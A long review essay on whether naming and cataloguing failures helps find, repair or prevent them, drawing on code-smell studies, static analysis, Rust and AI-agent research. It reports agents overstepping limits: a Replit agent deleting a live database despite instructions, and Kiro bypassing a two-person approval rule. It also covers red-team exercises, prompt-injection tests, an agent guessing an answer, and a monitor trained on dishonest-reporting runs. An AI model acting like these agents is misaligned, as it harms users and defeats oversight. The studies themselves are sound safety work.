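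Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe three public exercises in 2024 that brought in outsiders. They started from two criticisms of ordinary red teaming: that companies favour their own categories of harm over those users might name, and that popular lists of risks are too general to apply to a particular product.

In the first exercise, 457 people enrolled to test three language models online. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors or nonsensical plans from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide. These tasks resemble the advice that users complained about in the STAR comparison much more than most red teaming does. The organisers then recruited testers from the 30 highest scorers for an exercise at a security conference. These testers attacked office software under six categories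 of risk from a US government framework, and also had to judge how useful the framework was for red teaming.

Asking testers to evaluate the list as well as the software is a good idea that other red teams could easily copy. But the criticism of developers' categories prompted the exercises rather than resulting from them, and the paper doesn't report how the testers rated the six categories. The second exercise also replaced the developers' lists with another list imposed on the testers. To learn which harms users would name, organisers would have to let some participants work without any categories.

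### Estimating what nobody found

A grid shows which listed combinations are untested, but not how many failures remain undiscovered. Software inspectors have estimated that number with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Two teams search the same system separately, then compare their findings.

Suppose one team finds 30 failures and the other finds 20, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it found 40% of all the failures, then its 20 are 40% of the total, which must be 50. In general:

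estimated total = (first team's failures × second team's failures) / failures in common = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

Together the teams found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different failures, so about 12 remain.

The estimate assumes the teams search independently and all failures are about equally easy to find. Two teams that share a list break both assumptions. Suppose all 38 failures they found were on the list, and the system has another 100 that neither team would look for. The teams would still find 30 and 20 failures, with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be 50, because it covers only failures the teams could find.

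The bias remains if the teams sometimes look beyond the list. Suppose a system has 100 listed failures and 100 unlisted ones, and each team finds 60% of the first kind and 10% of the second:

| | Listed failures | Unlisted failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the system | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by each team | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Found by both | 36 | 1 | 37 |
| Found by at least one | 84 | 19 | 103 |

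The estimated total is 70 × 70 / 37, or about 132. The teams would conclude that they had missed about 29 failures, when they had missed 97. The estimate is too low because the shared list led both teams to many of the same failures, and the formula gives a lower total when the overlap is larger.

Dividing the list between the teams causes the opposite error. If the teams search for different categories, they will have few findings in common and the estimate will be too high. The estimate also depends on the teams agreeing on when they have found the same failure. If they gave different names to four of the 12 failures they both found in the first example, and counted them as different, the estimate would rise from 50 to 75.

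It would be sensible to give the list to one team and have another, equally skilled team search without it. Their findings would probably overlap less than those of two teams with the same list, but both would still tend to find the easy failures, so the estimate would probably still be too low. With enough teams assigned at random, this would also test whether a list helps red teamers, which no experiment has yet done. The answer is uncertain because checklists added so little in the code-review experiment. Conversations flagged by users could serve as a third search that no red team's list has influenced. Failures found only in the searches without the list would be the obvious candidates for its next version.

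## Whether a label leads to a repair

Finding and naming a failure does little good until somebody fixes it. A code smell usually comes with a suggested refactoring, but programmers often leave the smell alone, sometimes for good reasons. Developers of AI agents usually want to fix a failed run, but the name of the failure rarely tells them what to change, and a second run can succeed by luck even if they have fixed nothing.

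### Which smells programmers care about

Yamashita and Moonen's *Do Developers Care about Code Smells?* (2013) surveyed 85 developers hired through an online freelance marketplace. Of the 73 who completed the survey, 23 (32%) had never heard of code smells or antipatterns, 14 years after Fowler's book came out. Another 37 had heard of them but either weren't sure what they were or didn't use them. Only 13 (18%) applied them in their work.

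Of the 50 programmers who had heard of code smells, 26 were moderately or extremely concerned about them. Those who knew more about smells tended to be more concerned. Learning the names may make programmers care about design, or programmers who already care about design may be more likely to learn the names.

This concern seldom led people to look for smells systematically. Of the 50 people who answered a question about tools, only two used one designed to detect smells. Some respondents said they had no support from managers or had to weigh quality against deadlines. One disliked certain smells but usually ignored them because it was "not worth my time to try to convince the developer".

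More recent interviews found wider use of tools. Ribeiro, Fernandes and Figueiredo interviewed seven Brazilian developers for *A Preliminary Interview Study on Developers' Perceptions of Code Smell Detection* (2024). All seven worried about adding smells to their code, and five used detection tools at work. The other two cited company culture and more urgent priorities as reasons they didn't. One developer who used tools at work didn't use them in personal projects, because "there's no easier setup than no setup at all". The researchers recruited industry colleagues, so the interviews can't show that programmers in general have changed since 2013.

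Programmers also care about some smells much more than others. For the 2014 paper *Do they Really Smell Bad?*, Palomba, Bavota and colleagues showed pieces of code from three open-source programs to 15 students, nine professional developers from elsewhere and ten of the programs' own developers. Half the pieces had one of 12 smells, and the rest had none. The participants said whether they saw a design problem and, if so, what it was and how serious it was, from 1 to 5.

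| How participants saw the smell | Smells |
|---|---|
| Usually a serious problem | God Class, Complex Class, Long Method, Spaghetti Code |
| Depended on the example or the participant | Feature Envy, Refused Bequest, Speculative Generality |
| Mostly not a problem | Middle Man, Long Parameter List, Lazy Class (a class that does very little), Inappropriate Intimacy (two classes that depend heavily on each other), Class Data Should Be Private (a class that exposes its variables) |

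All the professionals recognised the God Classes, and their median rating was 5. Agreement was far higher than in the Lucene survey, probably because Palomba and colleagues chose examples that several people had already checked. They used only one example of each smell per program, so a smell's results can depend heavily on which example they picked. For instance, participants rarely objected to Refused Bequest in two of the programs, but in the third, where a class replaced 52 of the 53 methods it inherited, two thirds of the program's own developers identified the problem.

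The professionals described the God Classes as problems without anyone giving them the name, so they probably didn't need a catalogue to convince them. A catalogue might have more influence on whether people notice smells that are harder to see, but that influence isn't always useful. Students who had attended a three-hour seminar on smells identified Speculative Generality in 53% of cases, while the programs' developers never saw it as a problem. One professional pointed out that a general-purpose class that nothing uses yet may be there for a future release. Hall and colleagues didn't find more faults in code with this smell than in code without it, so the students may have learned to notice something that matters little.

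### How long smells last

A project's history shows what programmers do about code smells. In *When and Why Your Code Starts to Smell Bad*, Tufano, Palomba and colleagues tracked five smells, including the Blob and Spaghetti Code, through 579,671 recorded changes to 200 open-source projects. They ran an automatic detector on each file whenever a programmer added or changed it.

Most of the smells were present when the file was created. About 80% remained at the end of the period studied, and more than half lasted at least 1,000 days. Those that disappeared usually did so within about 100 days and ten changes to the file. A warning may therefore be most useful while a programmer is working on new code, although the study didn't test this.

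Tufano and colleagues also read 979 changes that removed a smell. They could tell what had happened in 821 of them:

| What the programmer did | Share of removals |
|---|---|
| Deleted the code | 40% |
| Rewrote the code | 33% |
| Added new code | 15% |
| Refactored | 9% |
| Restructured much of the system | 4% |

Adding code can remove a smell by accident. For example, if a new method shares variables with a Blob's other methods, the class may become cohesive enough that the detector no longer flags it.

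If about 19% of smells disappear and programmers refactor away 9% of those, then refactoring removes fewer than 2% of all smells. The share of deliberate repairs may be higher, because a programmer who rewrites a tangled method may well be trying to simplify it. When the researchers checked 1,107 of the detector's findings by hand, only 73% were real smells, and a programmer has no reason to repair the rest. But the results were much the same when the researchers repeated the analysis using only the confirmed smells.

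When programmers refactor, they often have aims other than removing code smells. Bavota, De Lucia and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation on the Innate Relationship between Quality and Refactoring*, examined 12,922 refactorings across 63 releases of three Java programs. Of these, 5,425 (42%) involved code with a smell, but only 933 (7% of the total) removed one.

Blobs received about three refactorings each, counting a class once for every release it appeared in. Complex Classes received about one for every four classes. Blobs may attract refactoring simply because they are large, but programmers sometimes broke them up. In Xerces, a program for reading XML files, they split a class with 100 methods into three new classes by moving 52 variables and 31 methods. They never refactored another Xerces class, which had 3,155 lines and 536 if-else statements. Bavota and colleagues think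 such classes are too difficult to refactor, so some of the worst smells may remain.

The 933 refactorings may not all have caused a smell to disappear. In Xerces, for example, the Long Method smell disappeared in 57% of the cases where programmers renamed a method, though renaming can't shorten a method. Programmers often move part of a long method elsewhere and rename what is left. The study compared whole releases, so it can't fully separate the effects of changes that programmers made together.

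### When it makes sense to leave a smell alone

A code smell may be a reasonable part of the design. In ArgoUML, a program for drawing software diagrams, two classes had 27 dependencies between them, which made them an example of Inappropriate Intimacy. One class represented actions in the program and the other managed their keyboard shortcuts. An ArgoUML developer told Palomba and colleagues that the connection was justified. Separating the classes could have made the program harder to follow.

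Repairing a real design problem may take more time than it saves. Suppose splitting a God Class takes 20 hours and saves half an hour on every later change. Programmers recover those 20 hours after 40 changes, which takes less than a year if they change the class once a week but ten years if they change it four times a year. The saving per change is also uncertain, since the evidence that God Classes slow maintenance is weak once researchers adjust for size.

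Refactoring can also introduce faults, and the risk is greater when other people's programs depend on the code. Yamashita and Moonen cite a survey of 33 developers of reusable software, who often postponed refactoring because it could break their users' programs.

The long survival of smells is therefore poor evidence either that catalogues have failed or that programmers have judged sensibly which repairs are worth the effort. Some programmers don't know about smells, and others are under pressure to deliver quickly. A better test would show half of a group a warning with the smell's name and a suggested refactoring, and the other half a warning that only marks the same lines. If the names help, the first half should make more repairs that save time later.

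### Redesigning agents after a diagnosis

The name of a code smell often suggests a particular repair, such as moving a method, but the name of an agent failure is usually less specific about the repair because the same failure can have several causes. If an agent stops too early, for example, its instructions may not say when the task is complete, it may have lost its instructions during a long run, or the coordinating program may have ended the run too soon.

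Cemri and colleagues tested whether MAST could guide improvements to ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a software company, and AG2, in which agents work by talking to each other. A model judge counted the MAST failures in each system before and after the changes.

For ChatDev, the researchers first rewrote the agents' instructions so that each agent kept to its role and followed the hierarchy. They also made a larger change, letting agents return to earlier stages instead of passing work in one direction only. ChatDev's success rate rose by up to 15.6 percentage points, but Cemri and colleagues concluded that such fixes weren't enough to make the systems reliable and that many of the failures would require more fundamental redesign.

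The clearer role instructions match a MAST category, "disobey role specification". But the trials had no comparison group of developers who read the same traces without MAST and made their own changes. They show that a team can improve a system after diagnosing it with MAST, but not how much the categories contributed. Some of the same researchers later ran this kind of comparison with AdaMAST, and the advantage of its lists over free-form reflection was uncertain.

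*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes an automated version of this work. Its starting point was a multi-agent system that often showed MAST failures and succeeded on 40% of programming tasks. A program then searched for better designs in three separate searches, each with different permissions:

| What the search could change | Success rate of the new design |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original system) | 40% |
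| Agents' roles and how they communicate | 47% |
| Checks on the work and the flow of messages | 53% |
| The number and types of agents | 30% |

The last search produced a design without verification, and the researchers attribute the drop to that omission. This is consistent with the claim in MAST that missing verification is a common failure, although the search was also allowed to change other parts of the system. Even the best design failed on 47% of the tasks. Each result comes from a single search, so repeating it with the same permissions might produce a different result.

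### A successful second run may be luck

Developers often test a repair by running the agent again. This can mislead them because the same agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. If an agent solves a task 20% of the time, three more attempts after a failure have a 49% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8³), even if nobody changes anything.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured this problem with three frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They ran each framework once on each of 200 web tasks, such as finding information or changing something on a website. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed and became the SymFail traces. Raters agreed moderately on the main category for these traces. The researchers also repeated 54 successful runs three times each. At least one repetition failed in 39 of the 54 cases, and 85 of the 162 repetitions failed in total,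 although the model was on its least random setting.

A run can also get the right answer without fixing the original problem. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but they couldn't extract the weather records from the web pages. On a rerun, they correctly answered 30% but admitted that they had relied on general historical patterns. The scoring program counted this as a success. Agents that the researchers had asked to reflect on their earlier answer said they couldn't determine the rate. This was more honest, but the program counted it as a failure.

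Luan and colleagues built SymTrace to reduce the role of luck. It records every exchange between the agents and their models and tools. To test a repair, SymTrace restarts the system and reuses the recorded replies up to a chosen step, checking that each request matches the original. It then adds an instruction and lets the agents continue with live models and tools.

Suppose an agent opens the wrong page at step six and reports a wrong price at step nine. If the developer reruns the whole task, the agent may happen to search differently at step two and never open that page. Replaying the first five steps puts the agent back in the same situation, with the same search results and messages. If it now chooses the right page, the instruction may have helped, and differences in the first five steps can't explain the change.

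Luck can still affect the steps after the intervention. When Luan and colleagues replayed runs up to the failing step without advice, the same failure recurred in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% for full reruns. The other attempts may have succeeded or failed in a different way. A fair test of a repair therefore also needs a control in which the agents get a similar retry without the diagnosis.

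### Intervening at a suspicious step

Luan and colleagues based their own repair method on four symptoms, which they derived from MAST:

| Symptom | MAST failures it draws on | Example of a sign in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Task-constraint violation | Disobey task specification | The output has the wrong format |
| Repeated or stalled progress | Step repetition; unaware of termination conditions | The agent retries an action without any new information |
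| Unresolved runtime condition | Fail to ask for clarification; task derailment | The agent moves towards an answer although an earlier error remains |
| Plan-action-outcome inconsistency | Reasoning-action mismatch | The agent claims to have finished after an unsuccessful action |

Fixed rules check each step for these signs. If a rule finds one, a model judge confirms or rejects the symptom, and the program calculates a score from the judge's confidence and features such as the type of step. SymTrace replays the run up to the first suitable step that scores at least 0.5. It then prompts the agent to reconsider, naming the symptoms the agent has shown and giving the evidence from the trace.

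The researchers compared this method with five others on all 536 failed runs. A repair counted as successful if the benchmark's scoring program accepted the new result.

| Method | Information added | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rerun | A note that an earlier attempt had failed or was uncertain | Up to 3 | 37 (6.90%) |
| Self-reflection | The earlier answer and a request to consider what went wrong | Up to 3 | 23 (4.29%) |
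| Critic | The earlier answer and standard advice to check assumptions and evidence | Up to 3 | 20 (3.73%) |
| Random step | General advice to recheck that step | 1 | 20 (3.73%) |
| Last step | The same general advice | 1 | 7 (1.31%) |
| Suspicious step | The symptoms and the evidence for them | 1 | 108 (20.15%) |

With one attempt, intervening at a suspicious step repaired nearly three times as many failures as rerunning the whole task did with up to three. It had the highest repair rate on all three frameworks, between 16% and 25%. The comparison with intervening at a random step, which also used replay and allowed one intervention, shows that a second chance partway through the run wasn't enough to produce most of the improvement.

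The experiment doesn't show that the categories produced the method's success either. Luan and colleagues point out that they tested the choice of step and the advice together. Agents at a random step got neither the category nor the evidence, so the method may have succeeded because it found a better place to intervene, quoted the evidence, named the symptom or did some combination of these. AgentRx's judges benefited more from evidence than from questions about categories, so the evidence is a plausible explanation here too.

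The researchers could separate these effects by replaying each run to the same suspicious step and changing only the advice. One group of runs would get general advice, another the evidence, another the name of the symptom, and another both the name and the evidence. If the name worked no better than general advice, and adding it to the evidence didn't improve results, the categories would be useful mainly for deciding where to intervene.

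The comparison methods were also fairly weak, because self-reflection and the critic used only the final answer. In a stronger comparison, a model would have read the whole trace and given advice in its own words, without using the four symptoms.

The figure for full reruns may also be too low. Since 499 failures remained after up to three attempts each, the researchers should have made at least 1,534 attempts (499 × 3 + 37). But they report only 1,021 model calls for this method, and an attempt normally needs at least one. The log may have missed some calls. If instead many attempts crashed before reaching the model, rerunning might work better than the table indicates.

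The scoring program can't distinguish a real repair from a lucky answer like the one about snow in Chicago, so some of the 108 repairs may have left the original fault in place. People could check this by looking for the named symptom in the new traces.

The method's effect on runs that would have succeeded is also unclear. Luan and colleagues tested the repairs only on failed runs, but a system that intervenes during a run must do so before the outcome is known. Their detector found a suspicious step in every failed run, and it might find one in many successful runs too, since these often contain errors. Suppose a system succeeds in 800 of 1,000 runs. If the method repairs 20% of the 200 failures, it adds 40 successes. If it also interrupts half of the 800 successful runs and causes a tenth of those to fail, it loses 40, and the success rate stays at 80%.

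A stricter detector might not help much. With a threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.5, the method would have intervened in only 78 of the failed runs and repaired 19 of them (24%), so the advice was only slightly more likely to work when the score was high. Intervening only after a separate test has rejected the result would probably be safer, and such a test can also block a fault before release.

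## Whether naming a failure stops it from recurring

A developer can repair one failed run and meet the same failure in another run a week later. Prevention means that the failure becomes rarer, which is harder to show than a successful repair because researchers have to establish that more failures would otherwise have happened. The best evidence comes from large software companies, where failures became rarer mainly because of compilers and a change of programming language. Studies of AI agents have so far measured related outcomes, such as how quickly a system recovers from a planted fault.

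### What would count as evidence

The number of reports isn't enough, because a name can change how often people report a failure. Suppose a company teaches its staff the name "memory poisoning" and how to recognise such attacks, and also adds a safeguard to its assistant:

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant runs | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Poisoned runs | 100 | 100 |
| Rate per 100,000 runs | 100 | 50 |
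| Share that staff report | 20% | 80% |
| Reports | 20 | 80 |

The failure has become half as common, but reports have quadrupled. Reports can also fall while the failure continues, if staff grow tired of filing them. The company therefore needs to know how many runs there were and to have a way of finding failures that doesn't depend on who has learned the name. For example, it could have people check a random sample of runs each month.

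A falling rate still doesn't show that the name or the safeguard caused the drop. Teams often name a failure after an unusually bad month, and the next month will usually be better whatever they do. A new version of the underlying model may also have removed the problem. Similar teams that adopt the safeguard later could serve as a comparison group. If their rate falls just as much before they adopt it, something else probably caused the drop.

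The definition also has to stay the same. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a list of AI technologies written before today's language models would now put most incidents under "other", but that revising the list makes earlier and later years hard to compare. They also ask whether a failure that recurs should count as one incident or several. If a database adds each repetition to the original entry, it can't show that the failure came back.

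### Warnings while programmers are writing code

Software companies use static analysis tools, which look for known kinds of mistake in code without running it. Facebook's tool, Infer, looks for errors such as using a value that may be missing, which can crash an app. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes the effect of changing when programmers saw Infer's warnings.

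At first, Infer checked the whole Android codebase every night, and its makers assigned 20 to 30 of the problems to the developers who seemed best able to solve them, but the developers fixed almost none. Once Infer began commenting on proposed changes during code review, developers fixed more than 70% of the problems it reported. The analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same, so better names or better detection can't explain the difference.

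Developers gave two reasons. A warning from the nightly list interrupted their other work and required them to recall how the code worked. It also often concerned code they hadn't written. A comment during review reaches the person who just made the mistake and is already discussing that code.

This comparison wasn't randomised. The nightly list included old problems in code already in use, while the comments concerned new ones, and programmers have less reason to change code that seems to work. But Sadowski and colleagues (2018) report a similar experience at Google in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*.

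| Company | When programmers saw the warnings | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | On a list made overnight | Fixed almost none of the 20 to 30 assigned problems |
| Facebook | During code review | Fixed over 70% |
| Google | On a central dashboard | Rarely visited it |
| Google | During a special week for reviewing warnings | Fixed 640 of the 3,954 they reviewed (16%) |
| Google | When the code failed to compile | Had to fix the error before they could build the program |

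The last row describes Google's strongest method. Engineers search the company's whole codebase for a known mistake, generate fixes automatically and send them to the teams that own the code. Once no cases remain, the engineers turn the mistake into a compiler error, so new code that contains it won't build. They chose errors over warnings because programmers ignored warnings.

One such check covers code that condenses an object into a single number. If a programmer changes the type of one field, that field can silently stop affecting the result. Google's engineers fixed 31 cases of this mistake while introducing the check. The check prevents almost all the cases it recognises, because code that doesn't compile can't reach users, so a before-and-after study is hardly necessary.

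Few categories are precise enough for this treatment. Google requires a compiler check to concern correctness rather than style and never to reject correct code. A check for God Classes would fail both requirements, since programmers can't agree on which classes qualify. The rules are looser for code review, where developers may take no useful action on up to 10% of a check's warnings. Google switches off checks that attract too many complaints until their authors improve them.

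The text of a warning can matter too. One check flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a function. About once a week, a programmer complained that the warning was wrong, although it never was. The function accepted only the placeholder "%s", and the programmers had used others. After the team added that fact to the message, the complaints stopped. Naming the mistake would probably not have been enough, because the programmers needed an explanation of it.

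Names may help more at an earlier stage, when someone decides that a mistake is common enough to justify a check. By January 2018, 162 people had contributed 733 checks to Google's Java tool, and Sadowski and colleagues note that contributors had often just spent time debugging the mistake their check detects. A shared catalogue could pass that experience on to people who haven't yet made the mistake.

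These checks don't protect against mistakes that nobody has written a check for. Facebook tries to learn about those from crashes, security reviews and reports by outside researchers. Zoncolan, its tool for finding security problems in the website's code, detected 43.3% of the severe security bugs. That was more than either manual reviews or outside researchers found, but the rest still had to be found by other methods. An AI team could similarly record the failures its monitors missed, and would learn more from them than from the number of alerts.

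### Removing a whole class of fault

Programs written in C and C++ can read or write memory that they shouldn't touch. For example, a program may write ten items into a space meant for eight, or use memory after giving it up. Attackers can exploit these memory-safety faults to take control of a device. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most code with such faults. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) argues for writing new code in safe languages to reduce risk across the whole codebase.

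Android, Google's operating system for phones, is the clearest case of prevention in software. According to The Hacker News (2025), Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024. ThreatDown reports that their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over the same period. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

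Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. One case is very little to base a rate on, but even five would make the Rust figure only one per million. People have also had longer to find faults in the older C and C++ code, and teams may have chosen Rust for different kinds of component, but neither difference seems likely to explain a gap this large.

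The fault can still occur in Rust. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the compiler can't fully check, such as controlling hardware. The one vulnerability was in such a section, and Google fixed it before release. A separate safeguard, which places inaccessible zones around some blocks of memory, would have kept attackers from exploiting it.

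Other kinds of vulnerability don't seem to have become rarer. If the counts and the percentages cover the same vulnerabilities, Android had about 293 in total in 2019 (223/0.76) and about 200 in 2024 (just under 50/0.24). Subtracting the memory-safety faults leaves about 70 others in 2019 and about 150 in 2024. The increase may mean that Android grew or that researchers looked harder for other problems, but it isn't evidence that the protection also reduced other kinds of vulnerability.

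Rust probably prevents more than memory errors. Among medium and large changes to Android, programmers had to withdraw Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and they may withdraw a change for any kind of fault. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, but the languages were not assigned at random.

The category was probably useful. Writing past the end of allocated memory and using memory after freeing it look like different mistakes, but a company that counts them together can see that a single change of programming language would address both, even if its programmers don't know the category's name. The company can also measure the result, because the category has a technical definition that doesn't depend on taste.

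### What an incident registry can show

Public records of AI incidents might show whether a known failure keeps happening. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent failures and of demonstrated weaknesses that became public between 2022 and September 2026. Kumar, HN and colleagues started with 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates so that several articles about one event wouldn't be counted as several events. Of the resulting records, 451 fall within the scope of OWASP's top ten for agents, and each of these has at least one OWASP category.

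The registry can show that a kind of failure has happened more than once and provide real cases for tests, but it can't show whether any failure is becoming rarer. Kumar and colleagues say their counts don't measure failure rates or the effect of safeguards, because nobody knows how many agent runs the records come from. News reports also seldom cover safeguards that work, and the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't indicate whether a safeguard worked.

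The registry's counts depend partly on how much gets reported. Kumar and colleagues analysed 336 records in which a language-model system or similar agent took the action itself. One security researcher's website was the first source for 75 of them, none of which involved actual harm. If that website had published half as much, the registry would contain noticeably fewer agent failures, even though agents would have behaved the same.

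Giving every record within scope a category doesn't show that the list covers everything important. The OWASP categories are broad, and 350 records have more than one. For 175 records, the categories came only from fixed rules. A second person checked all the records but could see the existing labels, so the check doesn't measure independent agreement. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

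The registry is more useful for finding what a test leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests that all use prompt injection. The registry lists 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. In one, which no InjecAgent test covers, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

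A known failure can also return in a different form. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 ways that the interaction between people and agents breaks down. All 12 occurred both when users took part in every step and when agents worked mostly alone, but the consequences differed. A journalist could close the window when Microsoft's Bing chatbot kept declaring its love for him. But Amazon's Kiro agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours when it bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and the customers affected had never used the agent.

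Wang and colleagues conclude that requiring approval, giving agents less autonomy and testing them on safety benchmarks would each miss some of the failures in their collection. The Kiro case shows why a rule alone isn't enough, since the agent had inherited an engineer's access rights and could bypass it. Withholding those rights would have made the action impossible however the agent reasoned, which is closer to what Google did with Rust.

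Their count was also incomplete. They checked a random 280 of the 2,775 database entries that their search had passed over and found 23 more relevant incidents. That suggests the search missed about 230, compared with the 695 they had. All 23 fitted the existing categories, which is encouraging for the list, but a later search with better keywords could find many more incidents even if failures had not become more common.

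### Safeguards built from production incidents

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, based safeguards on a catalogue of failures and measured the results. They studied 150 incidents, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies, in systems that combine parts such as a search component, a language model and outside tools. They sorted the incidents into 23 types of failure, and about half involved a silent decline in quality. Silent failures took 4.2 days on average to notice, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

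In one case, a routine job changed the model that a search component used to represent documents but not the one it used to represent questions. The component kept returning documents, but most were now irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. Nobody investigated until a user complained nine days later.

Paul and Nandy then built a test system with six components, planted one fault for each of the 23 types, and ran each test 100 times with and without each safeguard.

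| Safeguard | What it does | Effect in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Stops waiting for a component that keeps failing | The average fault spread to 0.4 components instead of 3.8 |
| Quality gate | Checks the output of one component before the next uses it | Caught 73% of silent declines in quality |
| Isolation | Gives each component its own memory and request limits | Faults affected 28% of simultaneous requests instead of 78% |
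| Semantic validator | Checks whether the content of an output makes sense | Caught 81% of errors that were in a valid format |
| Typed interface | Rejects data of the wrong type | Cut failures in passing data between components by 92% |

The system recovered in 8.4 minutes on average with three or more safeguards, compared with 28.7 minutes with basic monitoring. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that basic monitoring is a weak baseline, since many teams already have their systems wait and retry after an error. They measured the delay each safeguard adds but not how often it blocks correct outputs, and blocking them could make a strict safeguard unpopular.

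The experiment shows that the safeguards limit the damage from a fault that has already happened. It can't show whether failures became rarer, because the researchers set how often each fault occurred. Typed interfaces come closest to prevention, since they can reject bad data before another component uses it.

All the planted faults came from the catalogue that the safeguards were meant to address, so the tests also don't show how well the safeguards handle failures outside it. Some of them might well help. The quality gate measures how closely the retrieved documents match the question and raises an alarm if the score falls below 0.62. When the models were mismatched, the average score dropped to 0.41, and any other cause of such a drop would also have triggered the alarm, whether or not the catalogue listed it. But the gate would probably pass a false document that an attacker had written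 to match the question closely.

### Training a monitor on rare failures

A catalogue can also show which failures are too rare in a monitor's training data. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reads each action an agent proposes and decides whether to let it continue, ask the user a question or stop it. They labelled each unsafe run by the rule the agent broke, its mistake, the resulting harm and the source of the problem, with 8 to 12 categories for each. They then had language models write 512 more unsafe runs, 184 to fill gaps in the categories and 328 to target violations that the monitor had missed or safe actions that it had wrongly flagged.

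Each new run was paired with a safe run that was identical up to the decisive action. For example, an agent might prepare the same report in both runs but send it to an authorised person in one and to an outsider in the other. The monitor can't learn to tell the two apart by the subject of the report, because everything before the sending is the same.

With the new runs, failures to report problems honestly made up 7.9 times as large a share of the unsafe runs as before, and failures that began in an agent's stored memory made up 2.7 times as large a share. Environmental harm and faulty company policies remained almost absent.

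Gu and colleagues trained the monitor with and without the new runs and report that adding them improved it on all five of their measures. It stopped more unsafe runs in time and interrupted fewer safe ones. The table shows the results on five benchmarks by other researchers.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs it failed to stop in time | Safe runs it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 33.3% | 64.1% |
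| After the first stage of training, without the new runs | 35.4% | 81.8% |
| StepSafe-4B, after all training | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepGuard, the best earlier open monitor | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 without special training | 22.2% | 88.5% |

The improvement between the second and third rows isn't due to the new runs alone, because the later training also used a new method of rewarding the monitor for stopping at the right moment. Overall scores can't show whether the monitor improved on the rare categories that the new runs were meant to cover. It may have improved on common failures by seeing more pairs of similar runs with different outcomes.

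The benchmarks contain none of the runs that Gu and colleagues created, so the monitor didn't just memorise its training examples. This is better evidence of broader protection than Paul and Nandy's tests. But a new run can still contain a type of failure that the monitor saw in training, and the results don't separate those failures from new types.

The tests also replayed recorded runs, which ended when the monitor stepped in. A real agent might look for another way to do the same thing after being stopped. False alarms would also be a problem, because most real runs are safe and StepSafe-4B interrupts a fifth of safe runs.

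Gu and colleagues could test whether the protection extends to unlisted failures by removing every run with one type of failure from the training data, such as failures that begin in stored memory, and then testing the monitor on that type. Paul and Nandy could similarly design their safeguards around 18 of their 23 types and test them by planting faults of the other five. If the protection disappeared for the omitted types, developers would need to keep extending their lists as agents changed, but if it remained, a fairly short list might be enough.
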